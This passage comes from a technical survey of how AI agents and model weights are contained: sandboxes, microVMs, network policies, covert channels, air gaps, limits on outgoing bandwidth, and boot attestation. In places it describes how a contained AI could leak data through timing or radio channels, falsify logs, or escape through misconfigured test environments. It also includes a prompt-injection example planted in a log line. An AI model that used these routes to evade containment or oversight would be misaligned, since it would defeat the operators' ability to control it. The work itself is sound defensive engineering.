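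*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes a safety protocol for financial agents, requires WebAssembly for their tools and claims that it provides "bulletproof isolation". The architecture rules out direct attacks on the host's kernel but leaves the runtime exposed. If the runtime translates an instruction wrongly and omits a check, the program may reach the runtime's memory and gain the rights of the runtime's process. The functions the runtime supplies also make system calls on the program's behalf, so a mistake in one of them can give the program more access than the operator granted.

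The bigger drawback is that someone has to compile every tool into WebAssembly, whereas a coding agent normally uses a shell, compilers and packages that contain native machine code. WebAssembly therefore suits an agent with a few small, known tools much better than one that installs whatever the task requires.

### gVisor

gVisor runs ordinary Linux programs, but sends their system calls to a second kernel. gVisor calls this kernel the Sentry. It is an ordinary unprivileged process on the host. When an agent's command tries to open a file, the call goes to the Sentry, which works out what Linux would have done. If the file is on the host, the Sentry asks another process, the Gofer, to fetch it. The Sentry also has its own network software. It still needs some services from the host's kernel, but a seccomp filter restricts which ones it can request.

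An attacker who knows of a flaw in Linux's own file or network code generally can't reach that code from inside gVisor. The attacker would first need a flaw in the Sentry, and then a second one in the host's kernel that is reachable through the few calls the filter allows. *G-Fuzz* (2024) presents a tool that tests gVisor with large numbers of generated inputs, and reports that it found several real vulnerabilities in a version used in industry. Another tool, SecQuant, tries to quantify the benefit of isolation by combining known exploit code with an analysis of which system calls a container can reach. According to *From Hypervisor to Container*, container runtimes designed for security scored 4.2 to 7.5 times better on this measure than the default ones. The score measures exposure, so escapes aren't necessarily rarer by the same factor.

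gVisor's isolation reduces speed and compatibility. Its *Performance Guide* separates structural slowdowns, caused by passing every call through more software, from implementation slowdowns, which can improve because they arise where parts such as the network software are less mature than Linux's. The structural slowdown is greater for programs that make system calls more often. Engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant, writing for gVisor (2021), said that most of their applications made fewer than 200,000 system calls a second. If interception added one microsecond to each call, a program making 200,000 calls a second would lose 20% of a processor's time, and one making 2,000 would lose 0.2%.

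*Caging the Agents* (2026), on agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to the opening of a network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to sequential file reads. It calls both acceptable because each call to the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. That reasoning holds for agents that mostly call remote services, but a coding agent that runs a large test suite spends much of its time on files and would be noticeably slower. Some programs may also fail because gVisor does not reproduce every Linux system call. *G-Fuzz* counts 260 supported calls in a release from January 2021.

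### How hardware keeps a guest kernel away from the host

A virtual machine gives the guest its own complete kernel. A kernel is designed to run at the processor's highest privilege level and to write the page tables, but a guest with those powers could normally read all of the host's memory.

Processors with hardware virtualisation solve this with an extra mode and an extra table. While a virtual machine runs, the processor is in guest mode, where the guest's kernel has privilege level 0 and writes its own page tables as usual. The processor then looks up each address those tables produce in a second table, which only the hypervisor can write, to find the actual location in physical memory.

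Suppose a virtual machine has 2 gigabytes of memory. The second table then has entries for 524,288 pages of 4,096 bytes, and none of them maps to the memory of the host's kernel or another guest. If an agent's command exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it gains level 0 in guest mode. It can then read every file and process in the virtual machine and freely rewrite the guest's page tables. If it makes them point beyond the 2 gigabytes, the processor finds no entry in the second table, stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. In a container, the same flaw would have given the command control of the host.

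The arrangement is also fast because the guest kernel handles the guest's system calls without involving the host. *Quest-V* (2011), a paper on a research operating system, tested this with a program that created 40,000 processes one after another and found no obvious overhead from virtualisation.

The guest communicates with the host when it needs something the processor can't provide, usually a device. A program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, emulates the virtual machine's disk and network card. *Airlock* explains the usual protocol, virtio. The guest writes a request into shared memory, puts the request's address and length in a queue, and signals the monitor. The monitor reads the entry, carries out the request and writes the answer back. A hostile guest controls the address and length, so if the monitor fails to check them, it may read or write the wrong part of its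 own memory. An attacker who exploits such an error has code running in an ordinary process on the host.

The host's remaining attack surface is therefore the devices the monitor emulates, the part of the host's kernel that switches between guests, and anything the operator has deliberately connected, such as a shared folder. Accelerators are harder to isolate because a guest that uses one needs access to real, very complicated hardware.

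*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) judges gVisor's isolation weaker than a virtual machine's because the host kernel still handles some system calls. A virtual machine monitor also makes system calls to the host, so the difference is one of degree. But the monitor puts the host kernel behind a narrower interface, because an emulated disk has far fewer operations than Linux has system calls.

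### MicroVMs

General-purpose virtual machine monitors emulate many devices, including obsolete ones, which makes virtual machines slow to start and gives attackers more to target. A microVM has only a few devices. The best-known microVM monitor is Firecracker. Agache, Brooker and colleagues presented it in *Firecracker* (2020) as lightweight virtualisation for serverless computing, in which customers' code runs briefly on demand. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Amazon had built its serverless product on traditional virtual machines for security, and wrote Firecracker because customers wanted faster scaling than those machines could provide. Kata Containers puts each container in a lightweight virtual machine, so operators can keep their existing container tools.

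*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. At that speed, a host can start a new microVM for each job, but starting one for each command would take too long. Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel, and the host must support hardware virtualisation, which some rented servers don't.

The strength of the boundary also depends on what runs inside it. In the hosted platforms that *Tide* describes, the microVM contains the project, the processes the agent starts and the harness, which is the program that assembles text for the model and carries out the model's requests. A command that takes over the guest's kernel therefore also takes over the harness and any permission checks it performs. This is why *Airlock* enforces its rules from a second virtual machine.

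### SideKernel

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Prasakis set out to make it convenient after an informal survey suggested that most people who use such agents run them without a sandbox. He divides the problem into protecting two boundaries. The south boundary, between the sandbox and the host, protects the user's computer. The north boundary, between the sandbox and the rest of the world, protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from a hostile agent.

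SideKernel's monitor uses Apple's virtualisation software to start a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. A proxy on the host adds the user's credentials to requests for the model, so the agent normally doesn't hold them, though they pass briefly through the sandbox on the first login. A switch cuts off all outgoing traffic except to the model's provider. The user has to approve restoring that traffic.

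Other choices trade protection for convenience. SideKernel automatically shares the user's current folder with the guest in both directions, so the agent can change or destroy anything in it. It also makes any network port the agent opens available on the host, so a malicious agent could offer the user a malicious service. Prasakis lists both as risks he accepted. Network access is also all or nothing, because he has not yet built a way to permit particular hosts. An agent that needs one package from the internet must therefore be given access to the whole internet.

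Prasakis tested whether SideKernel and four other products had 23 useful features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the others had 12. He wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and no one has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. He did not measure its speed, so the design's effect on performance is unknown.

### A policy for one agent

An agent fixing a bug in a Python project on GitHub has different needs at each step, as it installs a package, runs the tests and pushes (uploads) the change to the project's repository.

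| Step | Files | Network destinations | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what to do (throughout) | None beyond the text it sends | The model provider's server | Key for the model |
| Install a package | Write to the package directory and temporary files | pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org | None |
| Run the tests | Read the project; write temporary files | None | None |
| Push the change | Read the changed files | github.com | Token that can write to the repository |

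The simplest arrangement grants all of this for the whole job, so a malicious package can read the GitHub token during installation, and a test can send data to any permitted host. A better policy separates the steps and keeps the credentials away from the agent. Most of the following comes from the design of Tracekit Box, in which each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM without a network card and all traffic passes through a proxy on the host.

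- The agent works on a copy of the project. The copy leaves out the version history and any file that usually contains credentials, such as private keys. The agent has no access to the rest of the host's disk.
- While it installs packages, the agent may contact the two Python hosts and the model's provider. When the tests start, it loses the Python hosts.
- The proxy looks up all network names itself, because a lookup can carry data out. It refuses addresses on the internal network, and the special address from which a cloud server collects its own credentials, even if somebody has put them on the permitted list.
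- The agent receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the model key. The proxy replaces it with the real key, but only in requests to the provider and only in the part of the request where the key belongs.
- The agent does not push. It returns a patch, which is a list of changes, and software on the host applies it file by file. A person then reviews the result, and the host pushes it to a separate branch with a token that works for this repository alone.

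Wang and Zheng use the same change from installation to testing to explain why a policy should be able to become stricter during a run. Sandlock can cut off network access when it detects that the test program has started.

Installing a package looks like the riskiest permission because it runs a stranger's code, which can read the whole project and tamper with the tests. Prasakis adds that a model may invent a package name that an attacker has already registered for malware. But if the policy holds, the code runs in a disposable machine without credentials and can contact only the Python hosts and the model's provider.

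The permission to push carries more risk, for two reasons. The first is that github.com hosts everyone's repositories, so a rule that lets the agent reach one repository also lets it reach a stranger's. If the agent reads hostile instructions that contain a stranger's access token, it could upload the entire project to that stranger's repository. Ghosh states that his system controls which servers an agent contacts, not what it sends them. Because the host machine does the pushing in the policy above, github.com can be removed from the agent's list of allowed servers.

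The second reason is that other machines will run what the agent pushes. GitHub can run a project's automation scripts after every push, often with access to the project's passwords, and those scripts are files in the repository. An agent that can change them can run code outside its sandbox without attacking any kernel. Ghosh blocks changes to such files unless a person explicitly allows them. His list doesn't include ordinary test files, which automation usually runs as well, so somebody has to read the tests too, or the automation has to run without passwords.

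Ghosh reports that all 13 of his end-to-end checks pass. In one, the proxy inserted a key for its permitted host and blocked it in another header (a labelled part of the request). He also fixed nine problems revealed by automated tests with generated inputs. These are the developer's own tests of a first version, which does not yet use the jailer, Firecracker's extra layer of confinement around the monitor.

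### When the agent's job is to change live systems

Returning a patch for review works for software development, but an agent that operates running services needs more direct powers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents an architecture for such agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The paper assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely and examines which limits would still hold.

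Only one of the design's seven layers concerns kernels. It runs agent-written scripts in gVisor or Kata sandboxes, with no credentials, no network access and a read-only system disk. The other layers give each agent its own identity, restrict what that identity may change, limit network destinations, check every tool use, keep secrets out of the model's text and watch for suspicious behaviour. The agent has no network route to the Kubernetes control system. Instead, it sends each request to a gateway that checks the tool's name and arguments, and separate tool servers hold the credentials.

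In one of his examples, an attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by reducing an online shop's checkout service to zero running copies, which shuts it down. A separate reader agent, which can't change anything, summarises the log for the planning agent. If the planning agent is still deceived and requests the shutdown, the gateway refuses because the number of copies is zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, the Kubernetes control system applies its own rule against zero copies.

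However, both rules specify a particular number, so a request to cut the service from fifty copies to one would satisfy them and could do nearly as much harm. In production the gateway would hold that request for human approval, and preventing the harm would depend on the approver noticing the problem. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that policy cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise, and that people tire of approving many requests. He also points out that the agent must be able to contact its model, so any data in the text sent to the model leaves the cluster.

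According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers managed gVisor sandboxes and Microsoft offers managed Kata ones, while Amazon's Kubernetes customers have to install and patch either system themselves. He leaves measurements of speed and resistance to attack to future experiments. He also warns that the design's many separate policies can become inconsistent unless operators test them against one another.

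## What can still pass when the software isolation holds?

A sandbox compares a program's requests with rules, but the host checks them one at a time, so information can leak even if every rule is right and every check works. Suppose an agent maintains a company's website and may read the private error log and post in the public bug tracker. If it copies a customer's address from the log into a bug report, the host allows both the read and the write because each is permitted. The host could forbid any program that has read the log from writing anything public, and military systems have long had rules of this sort. But then the agent could not report the errors it finds in the log, which may be its job.

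Information can also pass between guests without any request that an access rule covers. Two guests on one machine share its processor, memory and disk, so the work of one affects how fast the other runs, and no permission stops the second from measuring the slowdown. Closing every such path would require much more than denying access, because the host would have to ensure that nothing one guest does affects anything another can observe.

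### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel leaks information from a program unintentionally, whereas a covert channel is used to send information on purpose. Suppose a company's legal and sales departments share a meeting room, and the booking page shows only whether the room is free. If the lawyers book it for a whole week, the sales staff can guess that a large case has come in. This is a side channel, because the lawyers didn't mean to tell them. If a lawyer and a salesman have agreed that a Thursday booking means "lunch", they are using the same page as a covert channel.

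The booking page is also a storage channel, because one person leaves a mark that another reads later. In a timing channel, the receiver learns from how long something takes. If the departments share a printer and a salesman waits twenty minutes for one page, he can tell that somebody is printing a long document. On a computer, the free space on a shared disk can serve as a storage channel, and the speed of a shared cache as a timing channel. Lampson used "storage" for files that another program can read, and kept it separate from covert channels. Later writers divided covert channels into storage and timing channels.

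Covert channels are harder to stop than side channels because the sender cooperates with the receiver. A programmer can often fix a side channel by rewriting the program that leaks, as when encryption software is written so that its running time doesn't depend on the key. An operator can't count on rewriting a contained AI that is trying to signal. Random delays slow the signal, but the sender can repeat it until the receiver gets it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) points out that the sender and the receiver may be the same AI, because a model could hide information in a processor's internal state for its own later use.

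The surest remedy is to stop sharing hardware, so Mickens and colleagues would give the model and its hypervisor separate processor cores. Where guests have to share, the kernel can divide each shared part between them or clear it at each switch between guests, as "time protection" in the research kernel seL4 aims to do.

### What accelerators add

A GPU's driver is very large, and part of it runs in the kernel with full privilege. When a container uses a GPU, its requests go to the driver in the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver may give the container control of the host. A seccomp filter helps little, because most requests to the driver use the same system call and the filter can't read their details.

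A GPU can also read and write main memory without going through the processor, using addresses supplied by its driver. This is called direct memory access. Page tables don't limit it, because the processor uses them only for its own memory accesses. Without another safeguard, a program that controlled the GPU could use it to copy the kernel's memory or overwrite the kernel's instructions.

The input-output memory-management unit (IOMMU) prevents this. It sits between devices and memory and checks every address a device uses against a table the host wrote for that device. If the table has no entry for the address, the unit blocks the access and reports a fault. This resembles the second table that confines a virtual machine, and it has similar limits. The host has to switch the unit on and fill in the table correctly. The table grants access by whole pages, so a device that shares a buffer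 with a driver can also read anything else on the same page. The unit also doesn't protect the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights during inference.

With device passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine a physical GPU and sets the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only that machine's memory. The large GPU driver then runs in the guest's kernel, where a flaw in it exposes only the guest. But the hypervisor can no longer monitor the guest's requests to the GPU, and the guest interacts directly with the GPU's firmware. If the guest changed the firmware, the next guest would inherit the change. Mickens and colleagues would forbid direct device access and have the hypervisor relay every request. Babcock and colleagues complained in a 2016 survey of the field that virtualisation software hardly worked with GPUs, so an operator's choice between these arrangements is fairly new.

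A tool sandbox can often avoid all of this. An agent that edits code or reads web pages doesn't need a GPU in its sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere. The exception is an agent that trains its own models for AI research.

### Sharing a GPU with strangers

Cloud companies sometimes let several customers, or tenants, use one GPU. Security researchers have found failures at three different layers of this arrangement.

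*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that data could leak between jobs because some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast memory on the chip after each program. In a demonstration, one user of a machine recovered another user's conversation with a language model. Apple fixed the problem in newer chips, and the other makers turned to firmware or driver changes. The flaw did not affect Nvidia's GPUs, which most AI data centres use.

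In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced Rowhammer faults in the memory of an Nvidia workstation GPU. A single changed bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent, although the attacking program had no permission to write to the model's weights. Nvidia recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which repairs single changed bits. On that GPU, error correction slowed AI inference by up to 10 per cent and used about 6 per cent of the memory.

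The third failure was in ordinary host software. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could have taken control of the host and of every other tenant's work on it. Nvidia released a fix, and Wiz advised operators to separate tenants with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, in addition to containers.

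A company that runs its largest model on machines it shares with nobody avoids most of these problems, but it still has to consider the links between those machines. A large model is usually spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and the fastest links let one machine read and write another's memory without involving the second machine's kernel. The kernels set which memory regions each machine can access, and the hardware then handles each transfer. An intruder on one machine may therefore be able to reach weights held on the others, so it makes more sense to treat the whole cluster as one host and control what enters and leaves it.

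### What an air gap leaves

The strictest control at the network edge is an air gap, which removes every network connection. Nobody can then attack the machines over the internet, log in from another country with a stolen password, or send the weights out over a network.

But people still have to work there. They bring in data and software updates, carry out results and replace broken parts, and any of these can let something harmful in or something secret out. Updates tend to arrive late because somebody has to bring them by hand, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might add connections of their own to get around a technical problem. Networks isolated only by their settings are even easier to get wrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models got onto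 the internet during tests because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured.

Radio signals can also cross an air gap, and Babcock and colleagues noted that an AI might send them by adjusting details of its computation. Shielding against such emissions existed in 2016, but it was mainly in military use. This channel works only if someone nearby has a receiver and knows what to listen for, so it is a smaller worry than an employee being careless with a memory stick.

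Babcock and colleagues object that an air gap leaves test data and hardware unprotected. The AI is on the same side of the gap as its logs, the program that scores it and the disk firmware, so a log that a researcher carries out by hand may be false. Protecting the log requires a barrier inside the air-gapped system, between the AI and the place where the host writes its records.

Babcock and colleagues proposed several layers, arranged so that an AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking the one inside it. Intrusion detection would go in the outer layers, where it would be harder for the AI to notice or disable. The weak point is the AI's output, because people take it past all the layers at once. An image, for example, might contain a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the software that displays it. They considered it more critical to defend against outputs that let an AI skip layers.

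An air gap also rules out serving the public, since customers have to reach the model. Operators who need a connection can make it narrow.

### How long would a theft take?

The time needed to send something is its size divided by the rate of the link:

T = S / R

Sending one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) at one megabit (10⁶ bits) a second takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, which is the 93 days given earlier. Sending a short secret over the same link is almost instant.

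| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 3 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| A page of research notes | 3,000 bytes | 0.2 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| A large collection of source code | 100 megabytes | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| The weights of a model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The weights of a larger model | 5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 15 months |

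The same formula applies to covert channels, which are often slow. At ten bits a second, the key would take 26 seconds to leak and the one-terabyte model about 25,000 years. An operator who needs to protect a key therefore can't ignore such a channel, even though it is too slow to leak the weights.

A rate limit on outgoing data protects assets that are valuable only in bulk, such as weights or a large archive of users' conversations, but not passwords, keys or research ideas. It also does little for a tool sandbox, because an agent that attacks another company's server may need to send only a few kilobytes of commands. Nor does it prevent sabotage, because someone can alter the weights in place without sending anything out.

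Even for weights, a limit on outgoing data only delays a theft, and the delay helps only if someone is monitoring. Suppose the monitoring has a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing a transfer. The chance that a transfer goes unnoticed for T days is then 0.95 to the power T, which is under 1 per cent for 93 days. If the thief could shrink the weights to a tenth of their size, the transfer would take about nine days and would have a 62 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reason about detection in the same way in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, and estimate from tests on small open models that compression could cut a theft from months to days. The calculation above assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however slowly the thief sends the data. That is probably too optimistic, since a slow leak is harder to notice than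 a fast one.

The limit must also be high enough for customer traffic. If a service has a hundred million users who each receive 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes, it sends them 3 terabytes a day, an average of roughly 280 megabits a second. A link with that capacity could carry a one-terabyte model in about eight hours.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) discusses a stricter version, a limit on the total number of bits that leave a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes by any method. The imaginary service would use up that allowance in about five minutes, so a total limit suits a model with few users much better than a popular one. The paper suggests compressing the answers to ease this conflict. Text compresses very well and weights generally compress less well, so a provider could lower the limit without sending its customers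 any less. How much this helps depends on how far a thief can compress the weights, and the results of Brown and colleagues suggest that people may have underestimated how much compression is possible.

The paper also sketches an arrangement in which the most capable model never writes to the outside. A less capable model, the gateway, writes the text that users see and sends questions to the stronger model, which may reply with only a few bits. This is close to Yampolskiy's multiple-choice questions, except that the questions come from another model. The stronger model's help is therefore limited by the gateway's ability to formulate useful questions.

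### Published limits on weights

RAND and the SL5 standard recommend hardware limits on outgoing data, and Anthropic has published the most detail about using limits in practice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections added in May 2025 to guard the company's weights against most attackers, except those a state directs at the company. Of more than 100 new controls, the report singles out limits on outgoing bandwidth as relatively unusual and experimental, and calls them "preliminary".

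According to the report, introducing the limits had an immediate benefit because Anthropic had to find out how data was flowing out of its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. The main benefit, making it very difficult to copy the weights before somebody noticed, was still to come. In a post published with the report, Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to achieve this, even against an attacker who had otherwise broken in. Anthropic also wrote in the report that air-gapped networks might eventually be necessary and that the limits were a step towards them.

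In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed the limits first among ten notable controls. It described the weights as "multi-terabyte" and claimed only that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. It didn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing the weights would take. A rate limit can't protect small secrets such as passwords, which a thief can send out in a millisecond, but several of the other nine controls help protect them. For example, staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the password is right, which makes a stolen password of little use outside the company.

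Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of it, says that the limits were still listed but that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. State spies and sophisticated insiders remained out of scope, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It also expected the job to get harder, partly because it was adding computing capacity at several providers whose security varied.

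Anthropic changed its mind about isolated networks during the year. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, shows that in February it was considering a very small simulation of isolated networks with "green lines", its term for limited remote connections, and matching physical security. In May it postponed the first phase to September and wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to learn how much isolation would reduce productivity. It had done little work on the physical controls but still planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Its update gave neither a date nor a figure for the lost productivity.

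## How can operators tell that the host has not been altered?

Most of the limits described so far depend on software on the host, and anyone who has altered that software can switch them off. The operator can't rely on the host's own report of its state, because an altered kernel can falsify that report. The evidence has to come from hardware that the kernel can't change, which must start collecting it before the kernel runs.

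### From power-on to a running model

When a server powers on, the processor first runs firmware stored on the main board. The firmware loads a boot loader, which is a small program that loads the kernel. The kernel then starts everything else, including the program that runs the model. Each program hands full control of the machine to the next, so an attacker who alters the boot loader also controls the kernel.

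Secure boot stops the machine from running altered code. The publisher of a kernel signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the file hasn't changed since. According to *Raw Attestation with Secure Boot*, documentation from the security vendor enclaive, the firmware compares each signature with a database of approved ones and halts if it finds no match. The firmware must be checked too. On many servers, a hardware root of trust does this, a component whose code or key the manufacturer fixed in the chip.

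A signature identifies the publisher, but an old kernel with a well-known flaw still has a valid signature, so operators need to revoke old versions or set a minimum version. Someone may also have turned off secure boot, which a remote operator can't see.

Measured boot keeps a record of what the machine loaded. Each program computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short number derived from the program's contents, and changing a single byte gives a different hash. The program sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own registers. GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation* notes that the machine doesn't use this hash to check the next program, so an altered kernel starts normally, but the TPM has a record of it.

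An operator can use both methods together. The register numbers below follow Kunpeng, a Huawei brand of server processors.

| Stage | What secure boot checks | What measured boot records |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | The hardware root of trust checks the firmware | The firmware (register 0) |
| Firmware | The firmware checks drivers and the boot loader | Drivers (register 2) and whether secure boot is on (register 7) |
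| Boot loader | The boot loader checks the kernel | The kernel (registers from 8 upwards) |
| Kernel | The kernel can check the system disk and programs | Files, if the operator has configured this |
| Model | A key service checks the whole record before it releases the key to the weights | The weights, if the loading program hashes them |

The record can be trusted only if the first code that contributes to it can be trusted. MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity*, an entry in a catalogue of computer defences, identifies this code as the firmware's boot block. An attacker who could rewrite the boot block could make it send the TPM the hash of clean firmware while it loaded something else.

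### A hash chain with one changed component

A TPM has 24 registers, and a server loads many more components than that, so each register has to cover several. The TPM therefore combines each new hash with what the register already holds. In Intel's description, it joins the old value to the new hash and hashes the result:

new value = H(old value, hash of the component)

Software can only extend the chain recorded in the main boot registers. It can't set them to a value of its choice, and the chain begins again when the machine restarts.

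In a simplified example, each component's hash is a three-digit number and the register starts at 0. Each extension multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's number and keeps the last three digits. An attacker then alters the boot loader slightly, which changes its number from 275 to 276.

| Component | Its number | Register after a clean boot | Register with the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|
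| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 275, or 276 if altered | 159 | 160 |
| Kernel | 638 | 751 | 758 |
| Start-up options | 190 | 447 | 496 |

The kernel and the options are the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 447 to 496. The order also matters, since loading the kernel before the boot loader would give 693. The altered boot loader can't remove its own entry, because the firmware recorded that entry before the boot loader ran.

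An attacker could easily cheat the simplified rule by combining the altered boot loader with an altered kernel whose number is 631, which brings the register back to 751. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a list of the individual hashes. Intel's *TPM Event Logs* explains that a verifier can replay this list and compare the result with the register. If an attacker edits the list, it will no longer produce the register's value.

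### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets another computer, the verifier, obtain the record over a network.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a private key that stays in the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks the nonce, which rules out an old report from before the machine was altered.
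4. The verifier compares the register values with the ones it expects.

An altered machine might pass the verifier's request to a clean machine and return that machine's report. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a remedy in AMD's hardware for protected virtual machines. The guest can put 64 bytes of its own data into the signed report. If the guest includes the hash of its public encryption key, the verifier can encrypt its next message with that key, so that only the guest that requested the report can read it.

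Asad and colleagues also list mistakes that verifiers make. One is not keeping their own copy of AMD's root certificate, which could let an attacker on the network supply a false one. Another is accepting old firmware, which is genuine but may have known flaws.

A report protects the model only if access to something valuable depends on it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) presents a design in which the key to the model's weights depends on the report. The host stores the weights encrypted, and the program that will run the model sends a key service a signed report that includes a temporary public key. If the measurements in the report are right, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. A server with altered software can't get the key, so it can't decrypt the weights it stores.

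The attacker may then target the key service. If it runs in the company's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the policy to authorise themselves. The company can run its own key service elsewhere, although that is harder to build securely. It can also generate and keep the key inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

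### Where the expected value comes from

The verifier needs the correct measurement in advance, and somebody has to calculate it from the software the operator meant to run. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp inside a program, or a library whose version the developers didn't fix, is enough to change the measurement.

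Reproducible builds also protect against an attack on the machine that compiles the software. Suppose auditors approve the source code, but an intruder on the build machine adds a few lines that copy the weights. The altered program still has a valid measurement, which the operator tells the verifier to expect. Several parties can detect the change by building the program separately and comparing the results, unless the same malicious tool is on all their machines. Where exact reproduction isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or using a program that an independent party has built and examined.

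The measurement may also cover less than people assume. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in cloud virtual machines, the initial measurement on AMD's system typically includes only the virtual firmware. A report containing only that measurement proves little about the kernel and nothing about the model. To cover both, the owner has to extend the chain of measurements from the firmware through the kernel to the program that loads the weights.

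### After the kernel has started

A server may run for months after it boots, and the boot record doesn't change if somebody alters a file during that time. The kernel has to protect the system after boot.

Linux can check data as it is read from a read-only disk, using a feature called dm-verity. The operator divides the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a new block, which the operator also hashes. An 8-gigabyte disk has about 2.1 million blocks, and three layers of hashes reduce them to a single block. The hash of that block is called the root hash, and the boot chain records it. When a program later reads a block from the disk, the kernel recomputes the hashes on the path from that block to the root, and the read fails if even one byte has changed. dm-verity can't protect files that have to change, such as those in an agent's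 project.

The kernel can also require signatures on individual programs. This suits the model host, which runs a small, fixed set of programs, but not a tool sandbox, which has to run code that a model has just written. The rule is also weaker for scripts, because a signed Python interpreter can run unsigned Python code unless the operator restricts that too. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a kernel component that measures AI applications as they run, and gives an application its secrets only after attestation succeeds.

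An intruder may alter a program in memory without changing its files, by writing new instructions there and getting the processor to run them. The kernel can prevent this by never letting a page of memory be both writable and executable, and by refusing to make a writable page executable later. Mickens and colleagues propose that the hardware enforce such a rule on a contained model, so that it can't add code to itself. The rule doesn't prevent changes to the model's weights, which are data, or stop an attacker from misusing instructions already in memory. Some AI software compiles code while it runs, so it needs an exception to the rule.

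Administrator rights are another way around the boot checks. On an ordinary Linux machine, an administrator can load new code into the running kernel or start a different kernel without going back through the firmware. Kernel lockdown blocks both routes. Its integrity mode prevents administrators from changing the kernel, and its confidentiality mode also prevents them from extracting secrets from kernel memory. An attacker would then need a flaw in the kernel itself.

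To keep logs out of an intruder's reach, the host should send each record at once to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If it sends records once a minute, an intruder who gains control 40 seconds after the last batch can erase the records from those 40 seconds, which probably include the break-in. Numbered entries and a regular "still running" message help the receiving server detect a gap. Entries from after the break-in may be false, since the intruder controls the program that writes them. It is therefore better to record the guest's traffic and requests from outside, as *Airlock* and Mickens and colleagues propose.

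Resetting a virtual machine is simple, because the operator can delete it and start another from a verified image. Resetting physical hardware is harder, because the program that updates the firmware usually runs on the same machine, and altered firmware could falsely report that the update succeeded. A separate management chip avoids this problem by writing directly to the firmware's storage. The operator can then restart the machine and compare the TPM's register 0 with the expected value. Disks and network cards have their own firmware, which the TPM's record may not cover. The safest arrangement is to give guests only simulated devices, so that they cannot write to real firmware, and to retire or fully rewrite any device that a suspect guest controlled directly. The processor should also reject older firmware, or an attacker could undo the reset by installing a genuine version with a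 known flaw.

### Hiding a guest from its host

All these measures help an operator trust the host's kernel. A company that rents servers may prefer not to rely on that kernel, because the cloud provider controls the hypervisor, which can normally read everything in a guest's memory, including the model's weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area designed so that even the host's kernel cannot read or alter its contents.

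AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine in this way. According to Asad and colleagues, a small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and keeps it hidden from the hypervisor. The memory controller encrypts the guest's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. When the hypervisor takes over from the guest, the hardware encrypts the guest's registers too.

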